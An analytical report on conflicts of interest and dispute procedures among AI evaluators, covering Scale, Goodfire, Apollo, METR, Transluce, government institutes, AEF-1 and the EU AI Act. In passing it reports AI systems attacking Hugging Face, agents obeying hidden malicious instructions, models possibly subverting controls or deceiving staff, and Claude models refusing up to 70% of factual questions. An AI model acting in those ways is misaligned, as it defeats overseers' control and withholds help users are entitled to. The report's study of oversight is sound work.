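Scale AI sells developers the human-written examples they use to train models, and it also ranks models on its own leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale may therefore rank models from Meta, Meta's rivals and Scale's own customers on the same leaderboard.

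The most plausible bias would come from the training data. If the same company writes a developer's training examples and the test questions, the two may resemble each other even if nobody leaks anything, and the developer's model would then look better than it is. Scale keeps many of its questions private. It has also said that it lists a model only the first time the model's developer encounters a set of questions, because a developer could record them during the test. These measures protect against one kind of leak, but they don't prevent Scale's tests from resembling the training data it sells.

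After the deal, Scale said that it remained independent and would not share customers' confidential information with Meta. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. Google and OpenAI reportedly still cut back their work with Scale. They were probably more worried about their secrets than about their rankings. No published analysis appears to show that Scale's leaderboards favour Meta or Scale's customers.

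Rivalry also complicates criticism of Scale, which made the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended the benchmark and later withdrew its recommendation. Because OpenAI competes with Meta, an investor in Scale, readers might question its motives, but they can better judge whether it was right by examining the tasks it called faulty.

Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, trains coding models and buys models from larger developers. It also runs FrontierCode, a benchmark updated in October 2026 that grades AI-written code on whether a software project's maintainers would accept it. A company that sells coding agents sees a lot of rejected code, so it is well placed to design such a test. But Cognition will naturally test for the qualities it has worked hardest to give its own product, so it could favour that product without meaning to.

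In November Anthropic cited a FrontierCode score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. This is weak evidence that the test is fair. A rival probably wouldn't advertise a test that was crudely rigged against it, but Anthropic chose which models to compare and which benchmarks to mention. Cognition would presumably answer a charge of bias by saying that the test's standards come from maintainers. Outsiders could check that by having maintainers grade a sample of the same code without knowing which model wrote it.

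### Goodfire

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four groups that would assess the company's models from inside the company. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are established evaluators. The fourth, Goodfire, is a San Francisco company that sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, joined the funding round described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* calls this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire's earlier seed money came partly from a fund that Menlo runs with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a scientific reason for investing, saying he considers interpretability among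 the best ways to make models understandable.

A Goodfire shareholder that competes with OpenAI might like a harsh assessment of OpenAI, but OpenAI is also a possible buyer of Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners are not desperate to please OpenAI. The two ties create opposite incentives, but they may not cancel out, because a company could soften a finding about one model and overstate a finding about another.

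Goodfire's product may matter more than its shareholders as a source of conflict. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, says Goodfire's Silico tool lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training. Goodfire will use its platform to monitor and debug training at OpenAI, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire helped to repair a training run and later judged whether the resulting model was safe, it would be reviewing its own work.

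Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and he seems to be right, based on the published description. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, which gives outsiders something to check. But the public may see the word "assessor" and mistake Goodfire's involvement for independent reassurance. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the announcements establish the investment and the assessment, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire could easily clarify this.

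### Apollo Research's monitoring product

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It set up a separate product team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents and now offers one called Watcher. Apollo argued that safety tools fell far short of what was needed and that a non-profit would struggle to meet the demand. It expected AI safety to become a large market and said, "We actively intend to build out and shape this market."

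Apollo is now examining OpenAI's monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether its models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Finding that a leading developer's monitoring misses a great deal would help Apollo sell its product Watcher, while finding no problems would please a developer whose cooperation it needs. Because Apollo has a reason to err in either direction, readers can't correct for bias by assuming that its conclusions are too harsh or too lenient.

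Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. These are sensible rules about developers' money, but none covers Apollo's interest in selling its own product, which it announced two months later. Apollo's separate product team partly addresses this conflict.

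There is no evidence that Apollo has exaggerated a fault to sell Watcher. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed that METR, a non-profit, will also assess its monitors, which may soon allow a useful comparison. If METR and Apollo examined the same monitors and found similar weaknesses, Apollo's interest in selling Watcher would be a poor explanation for its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another contrasting arrangement, in which Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

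An evaluator's staff can also have a personal interest in the company they assess. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, notes that one person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's checklist still listed "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the person didn't yet work there. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but to judge how much they mattered, readers would also need to know how much that person influenced the conclusions.

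### Rivals that test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing realistic scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all. A rival developer has the skill to design such scenarios and no reason to protect the model it is testing.

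A company testing a rival's model has a reason to make it look bad, but some findings have favoured the rival. Anthropic, for example, found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Such findings are more persuasive than those that favour the tester, though a company might also publish a few of them to make the rest look fair.

OpenAI asked models factual questions and found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of them, so they made few mistakes but also gave few answers. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong. The choice of scoring therefore affects which company looks better, since Claude does better when errors are counted and OpenAI's models do better when correct answers are. Publishing both numbers lets readers decide which matters more to them.

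Companies that test each other's models could also go easy on each other, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards, and the arrangement depends on goodwill. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although it said it would still allow safety tests. Reciprocal testing is a useful supplement, but the public shouldn't depend on it because the companies can end it after a dispute.

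### Governments that test foreign models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose job is to promote American business. When the government renamed the center in June 2025, it asked CAISI to evaluate AI systems, including foreign ones, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost and security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI also measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but it had no equivalent test for the American government's narratives. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick,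 presented the results as proof of American leadership.

CAISI had an interest in this conclusion and some freedom to choose tests that would support it. The conclusion may still be right. DeepSeek itself put its later V4 model three to six months behind the leaders when it released the model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Anyone who doubts the security findings can also download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests. CAISI's conflict would be more worrying in a favourable report on an unreleased American model, because few outsiders could check it.

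Britain's AISI is in a similar position. It belongs to the department that tries to attract AI companies to the UK, and in 2025 the government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI still reported the Mythos 5 incident, which was embarrassing for Anthropic, so the tie evidently doesn't prevent all criticism. A fixed legal duty to publish, with narrow exceptions for security, would give officials less room to favour a partner.

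### Why tolerate these ties?

The people who build AI systems often know best how those systems fail, but they may also have conflicts of interest. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* treats this as a trade-off and proposes nine criteria, applied in two steps, to identify which organisations are capable of developing an evaluation and which are suitable. Checking both makes sense, because an evaluator's independence is of little use if it can't build a working test.

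Sales also pay for testing. Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath might have been smaller or might not exist. LMArena lets the public compare models for free. Selling products can also make an evaluator more independent. If a thousand ordinary businesses bought Apollo's Watcher, Apollo could more easily risk offending OpenAI.

These arguments support letting a builder design a test more strongly than they support letting it mark the answers. Design takes rare expertise, but once the tasks and marking scheme exist, another organisation can often run the test for much less money. Cognition could keep designing FrontierCode while someone else ran it on Cognition's models. This wouldn't remove the bias that comes from Cognition choosing what to test, so an outsider should also review the choice of tasks.

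### Disclosure, recusal, separation and bans

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and should be the minimum. The FrontierMath case shows that sponsors' roles must be disclosed before people contribute to a benchmark or rely on it. An evaluator should refuse any contract that lets a sponsor keep its role secret. AEF-1, a standard from a forum of AI evaluators, requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns shares in them, which would cover Anthropic's stake in Goodfire if Anthropic still has it.

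Readers may not know how to adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Evaluating a model is a very different task, but the same problem seems to apply. Disclosure works better when readers also get hidden test sets or raw results to check.

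Recusal, which keeps a person with a conflict out of the decision, works well for individual ties such as shares or a job offer. Medicine has long had rules for this, and they tend to cover more than current employment. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and American heart associations, which count ties to a company that makes a competing product. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. This keeps the member's expertise and reduces their influence. An evaluator could do the same with a researcher who is negotiating for a job at a developer.

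Recusal is less useful when the whole organisation has the conflict. Scale could decline to rank Meta's models, but its customers would then lose information, and its rankings of Meta's rivals could still be biased.

An organisation that sells products and evaluates models can put the two activities in separate business units with different staff. Investment banks tried something similar after their analysts had praised the shares of companies that the banks wanted as clients. In a 2003 settlement worth about $1.4 billion, ten American firms agreed to separate research from banking and to stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that analysts became less likely to issue optimistic recommendations afterwards, but that their recommendations became less informative overall. At Apollo, having separate teams would achieve little if the product team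 could see draft findings or if evaluators' pay depended on Watcher's sales.

A ban is the most reliable remedy, but a broad one would also be the most disruptive. If no evaluator could build or sell any AI product, Goodfire and Apollo would have to choose between their businesses and their assessments, and the field would lose some of its few experts. A narrower ban, which only stopped evaluators from selling to the companies they assess, would be much less disruptive. Apollo could sell Watcher to banks and hospitals, but not to OpenAI while it was assessing OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire could help OpenAI debug its training or formally assess the result, but not both. Arthur Andersen had this kind of conflict with Enron, which paid it for consulting as well as auditing.

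The strictness of conflict-of-interest rules should depend on how people use the result and whether they can check it. For a public coding leaderboard, disclosure and occasional reruns are enough, because customers who doubt the ranking can try the models themselves. But outsiders can't repeat a confidential assessment that lets a dangerous model go on sale, so nobody with a financial stake in the developer, a rival or a remedy for the model's faults should make the final decision.

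## What rules and dispute procedures do AI evaluators follow now?

AI evaluators mostly write their own rules on independence and conflicts of interest. The closest they have to a shared rulebook is AEF-1, a standard published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR also contributed to the standard, so some of the evaluators that follow AEF-1 helped decide what it requires. American accountants likewise wrote their own auditing standards until Congress created the PCAOB.

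### AEF-1

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access to an AI system, its independence from the company that provides the system, and its transparency about how it conducted the evaluation. The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete when they report their work.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the standard, quotes its requirement that the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A group owned by OpenAI therefore could not meet the standard when testing OpenAI's models. Most other ties only have to be public, so an evaluator partly owned by a rival developer could still carry out the evaluation. Bak-Coleman notes that the checklist also includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

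METR applied AEF-1 to its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have adopted the standard too. But nobody appears to enforce it. Evaluators choose whether to use it, and they fill in their own checklists. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, says that conditions like these should be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced".

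An evaluator that lied on the AEF-1 checklist would mainly risk its reputation, while an accredited certifier that lied about its independence could lose its accreditation. The checklist does make a lie a little easier to expose, because a journalist can disprove a false "No" more easily than a vague statement about valuing independence.

### METR's "reasonable person" test

METR also has its own conflict-of-interest policy. On its website, it commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. To decide which conflicts matter, staff write down the full details of each potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust" in the result.

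This test can catch ties that a checklist might miss, such as a close friendship with someone on the developer's safety team. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to guess how outsiders would react. A colleague of three years will probably worry less about a researcher's old job at OpenAI than a stranger would.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how the policy and the checklist can differ. METR disclosed that one contributor had discussed a job with Anthropic, although the checklist question didn't cover such discussions. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so a job there could have been very valuable.

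METR's own test also covers what the person contributed, so METR could have gone further. Recusal would have been even safer, but METR might have lost someone who knew the material well.

METR's secrecy rules may also make it harder for colleagues to notice a biased judgement. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which apply to developers' secrets and to METR's own funding and relationships with AI laboratories. METR needs strict rules because it could lose access after a leak, but colleagues outside a silo can't challenge a conclusion if they haven't seen the evidence for it.

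### OpenAI's promise and its November terms

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and people in the field were still shaken by an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The Forum published its open letter six days later. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wanted developers to use several evaluators with different expertise and to protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Several signatories headed evaluation groups, which would benefit from these conditions.

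OpenAI soon published its own principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix what assessors find before the findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's tests are unreliable, because customers may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

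In November OpenAI announced its pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce published a detailed account of its terms, and some of Apollo's are public too. They fall short of what the letter's signatories wanted in several ways:

| Subject | September letter | OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | Selected models, records and tests. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides |
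| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant people | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redactions | Only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
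| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can take concerns to the board's safety committee, which will also receive its full report |

Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December, to review the company's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. This is much more than outsiders usually see, though Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the review with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

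OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The security check is reasonable, since these people will handle unreleased models. The conflict-of-interest check is odder, because OpenAI is screening its own assessors and has less reason to object to someone who hopes to work at OpenAI than to someone who is negotiating with Anthropic.

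OpenAI published the pilot's protocols, which also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A compulsory wait between assessing a company and working for it, like the cooling-off rule for auditors, is probably more important than one before the assessment, because a researcher who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to soften the report's criticism.

### What the evaluators can publish

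Transluce has editorial control over its report, so OpenAI can't rewrite the conclusions. But OpenAI will see the report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so these requests could cover most of the evidence. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model. Much of the value of working inside a developer comes from studying models that outsiders can't see. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the safety committee would learn of it but the public would not, at least until OpenAI released the model.

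Apollo's rules on interviews are stricter still. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned a monitoring system.

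There is a good argument for attestation, since employees misremember things and offhand remarks are poor evidence. A formal statement also makes the company answerable if the claim is false. But the rule gives OpenAI control over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it, and engineers may say less if they know the company has to be involved in the conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Nobody has agreed on a detailed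 standard for embedding, but AEF-1 was nearly a year old by then, and the Forum's letter had set out what access many people in the field considered necessary.

Developers generally treat outside assessment as an optional addition to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, describes internal teams as carrying out the main risk assessments, with third parties confirming or supplementing them "where appropriate". Letting the developer decide how much an outsider sees is consistent with that view, but it is harder to justify if the public is supposed to rely on the outsider instead of the developer.

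### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

The pilot led to its first public argument within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public during ongoing talks, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

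OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone, along with records of training, monitoring and suspicious behaviour. The word "selected" gives OpenAI a lot of freedom to choose what it shares, but the promise covered more than one model. If Meinke described the offer accurately, Chen's point that this was only the initial access doesn't fully answer him.

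Apollo also seems to need more access to do its task. It agreed to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Part of one model's training might provide evidence about the first claim, but very little about internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess these claims, and that conclusion seems right if the offer was as narrow as Meinke said.

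Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. Apollo may have decided that some access was better than none, especially since it had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It calls that right essential to the pilot. The right also lets Apollo use publicity to seek better access.

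### Who hears a complaint at OpenAI?

Transluce's terms include a procedure for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions. A complaint goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also go directly to the committee if the earlier steps aren't enough.

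Transluce calls the committee independent. But the boards of the foundation and the company consist of almost the same people, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of OpenAI. It lists only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, as not also sitting on the company's board. Kolter has chaired the committee. Christiano founded the research group from which METR later split off, so he is unlikely to be hostile to outside evaluation. The committee may well give Transluce a fair hearing, but its members are still directors of the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge of disputes between OpenAI and Transluce.

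Delay may be a bigger practical problem than bias. Transluce's published terms set no deadlines for decisions. If the contact, the executives and the committee each took a week to consider a request for more transcripts, the process would take up half of the six-week pilot.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the same committee after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment teams. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Their account is disputed, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right, a better complaints procedure for evaluators won't help much, because employees who are afraid to talk won't tell an evaluator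 what to complain about.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report with METR for a review in October 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is useful because an evaluator with both versions can see exactly what the public is missing and judge whether the omissions are misleading.

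Transluce controls its OpenAI report, apart from the redactions and the ban on discussing internal models. METR's formal position was weaker in October 2026, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because the writers know the company could use it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar terms on redactions. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic's heavy redactions in November affected its findings, and Transluce can do much the same at OpenAI. In both cases, the developer has a large say in whether the redacted evidence is disclosed.

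### No neutral judge

Anyone can criticise an evaluation in public, but the formal power to settle a dispute usually belongs to one of the parties:

| Dispute | What the objector can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce wants more access at OpenAI or objects to a redaction | Go to its contact, then executives, then the safety committee | OpenAI or its foundation |
| Apollo wants to publish what an OpenAI employee said | Ask for an attestation, find independent evidence or report the refusal | OpenAI, unless Apollo finds the evidence |
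| OpenAI thinks Transluce's conclusion is wrong | Respond to the draft or publish a reply | Transluce |
| Anthropic disagreed with METR's October 2026 review | Comment on it, redact it or veto it | METR on the conclusions, Anthropic on publication |
| An outside scientist thinks an evaluator is wrong | Write to the evaluator or publish a criticism | The evaluator |
| An outside scientist thinks a developer has hidden too much | Complain publicly | The developer |

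METR needed no permission to evaluate DeepSeek and Qwen models because the developers had already released them for anyone to download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these evaluations as having had "No company involvement", and the developers had no chance to redact anything.

The scientist in the last two rows is in the weakest position. Neither the September letter nor Transluce's published terms gives outsiders a way to have a result reconsidered. This is a serious omission because an evaluator and a developer may both be content with a false clearance. The letter's signatories wanted developers to give independent researchers broader access, which would at least provide more evidence for a complaint.

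The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a neutral body to accredit and fund evaluators. It describes AI safety claims as relying entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is roughly true of unreleased American models, but "entirely" is too strong given METR's work on Chinese models and the evaluations that governments run.

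Disputes about redactions would be the easiest to hand to a neutral referee. The referee would read the disputed passages in private, listen to both sides and decide whether each passage contained a real secret. Judges do this regularly with confidential documents, and it wouldn't require repeating an evaluation or knowing how to train a model. A developer and an evaluator could name a retired judge in their contract and agree to accept the ruling within a week. Disputes about access are harder, because the referee would need to understand which data an evaluator requires.

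### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In late 2026 Bak-Coleman published two articles attacking the evaluators' claims to independence. After the first, people involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, and he wrote the second about its loopholes.

His best point is that the checklist question about employment covers only the present. An evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or who starts there next month, can truthfully answer "No". He found that METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other developers, credited someone who had recently left OpenAI to join METR, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention that person's previous job. He also found that a co-author of a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and was listed as a contributor to that model's system card.

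AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A sensible reading would include a recent job with the developer, and certainly work on the model under evaluation, so the requirement covers more than the checklist does. But people in a hurry tend to answer only the questions they are asked, and the Frontier Risk Report shows how the general rule can fail to produce a disclosure. The Forum could fix this by extending the checklist question to cover the past few years and any current talks about a job. Readers should have this information even though a former employee isn't necessarily lenient, and some leave because they think the company is reckless.

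AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but, as Bak-Coleman correctly notes, it doesn't bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic could therefore control a group that evaluated OpenAI, as long as the group disclosed Anthropic's shares. The Forum's September letter is stricter, since its signatories wanted no frontier AI company to own or govern embedded evaluators. Adding a few words from the letter to AEF-1 would close the gap, but it wouldn't rule out a small investment such as Anthropic's in Goodfire, which gives a rival an interest in the evaluator but not necessarily any control.

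Bak-Coleman also describes a hypothetical case in which a man who co-founded an AI company gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group, and she offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating the company. He says no specific question in the checklist would reveal this. The case is far-fetched, but in a field this small, a researcher could easily have a brother or flatmate who works for a developer. METR's reasonable-person test would handle such ties better than a longer list of relatives, if staff volunteer the information.

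Two of his other complaints are harder to resolve. One is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could ask anyone who provides more than, say, a tenth of its income. The other is that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He is right, but no disclosure rule could stop that, and a legal right of access would do more to prevent it.

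### Ties to effective altruism

Donors linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, have paid for much of the work on AI safety. Many in the movement believe that AI could threaten human survival. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities create supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

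Ties between evaluators are easy to find. METR's former chief operating officer, who sits on its board, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. This matters if evaluators are supposed to check one another, since METR might find it awkward to publish a damning review of Transluce. Staff also move from evaluators to developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AISI.

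Bak-Coleman makes exceptions for a few members of the Forum, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, but he argues that the problem is the overall structure, whatever any individual has done. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies.

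The comparison fairly describes how the arrangement looks, but it leaves out the fear of extinction that many AI safety donors and researchers share. That fear could make them too ready to believe bad news. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank" claims, so he presumably worries about this bias more than many people in the field do. He doesn't show that money or beliefs have changed a particular finding, though outsiders would find that hard to prove even if it were true.

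Shared beliefs may do more harm by leading evaluators to neglect some risks. If most evaluators think extinction is the greatest danger, they may spend too little on fraud, discrimination or harm to children. Transluce's work on mental health and child safety shows that the field does study other harms. The Forum's letter also had signatories from well beyond effective altruism, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of extreme claims about AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. However, they endorsed conditions for embedding evaluators, not the independence of any particular group.

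Bak-Coleman and METR agree that the standard is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the result less after learning about the ties. They disagree about the answer, and both have been guessing. METR could find out by giving one group a summary of an assessment and another group the same summary with a full account of the staff's and donors' connections, then comparing how much each group trusted the assessment. Ideally, someone other than METR would write that account.

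## What do laws and legislative proposals require of AI evaluators?

If a law specified which ties were acceptable, evaluators would have less need to guess which ones trouble outsiders. The European Union already has some rules of this kind, although the strictest won't have much practical effect until the end of 2027. The United States has a voluntary agreement, a few state laws and a growing number of bills.

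### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, developers themselves assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Notified bodies mainly assess products that already need such an assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, and biometric systems whose developers haven't fully followed the official technical standards. The rules for notified bodies are strict, but they cover a fairly small part of the market.

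Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. Its managers and assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also can't do anything, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independence of judgement (SpringLex, *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies*). According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the body must document how it stays impartial throughout its organisation, staff and assessment work.

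Article 31's rule on competitors is stricter than AEF-1, which lets a rival control an evaluator if the evaluator discloses it. Goodfire, which has taken money from Anthropic, might not be allowed to certify a high-risk system made by OpenAI. Article 31 removes several conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its notified body, which therefore has an incentive to please the developer. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

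Under Article 37, the European Commission must, where necessary, investigate when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If the doubts prove justified, it asks the member state to act, and if the member state doesn't, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. The same arrangement exists for medical devices, where lawmakers tightened supervision after the PIP breast implant scandal. Member states can also fine a notified body up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the independence rules. A researcher could send the Commission evidence that a notified body was incompetent, but Article 37 gives the researcher no right to a decision.

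Appeals get much less attention. The European Commission's *Article 44* requires notified bodies to give reasons when they suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate, and requires an appeal procedure against their decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued". The Act doesn't specify who hears the appeal or who can bring it. The mention of issued certificates could be read broadly, to let an outsider appeal against a certificate that the notified body should have refused, which would be a rare remedy for a false clearance. It is at least as plausible that the phrase only covers developers who want to dispute the conditions in their own certificates. Anyone can also complain to a national market surveillance authority that an AI system breaks the Act, but that complaint concerns the system, and the authority could fix the system without examining how the notified body came to pass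 it.

In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so authorities can use the extra time to approve enough of them and avoid the kind of shortage that medical device makers faced in 2021. The delay also means that nobody will know for at least another year whether Article 44 appeals work.

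### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

Notified bodies have no role in the rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks" themselves. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to also bring in independent external evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator but couldn't appoint one.

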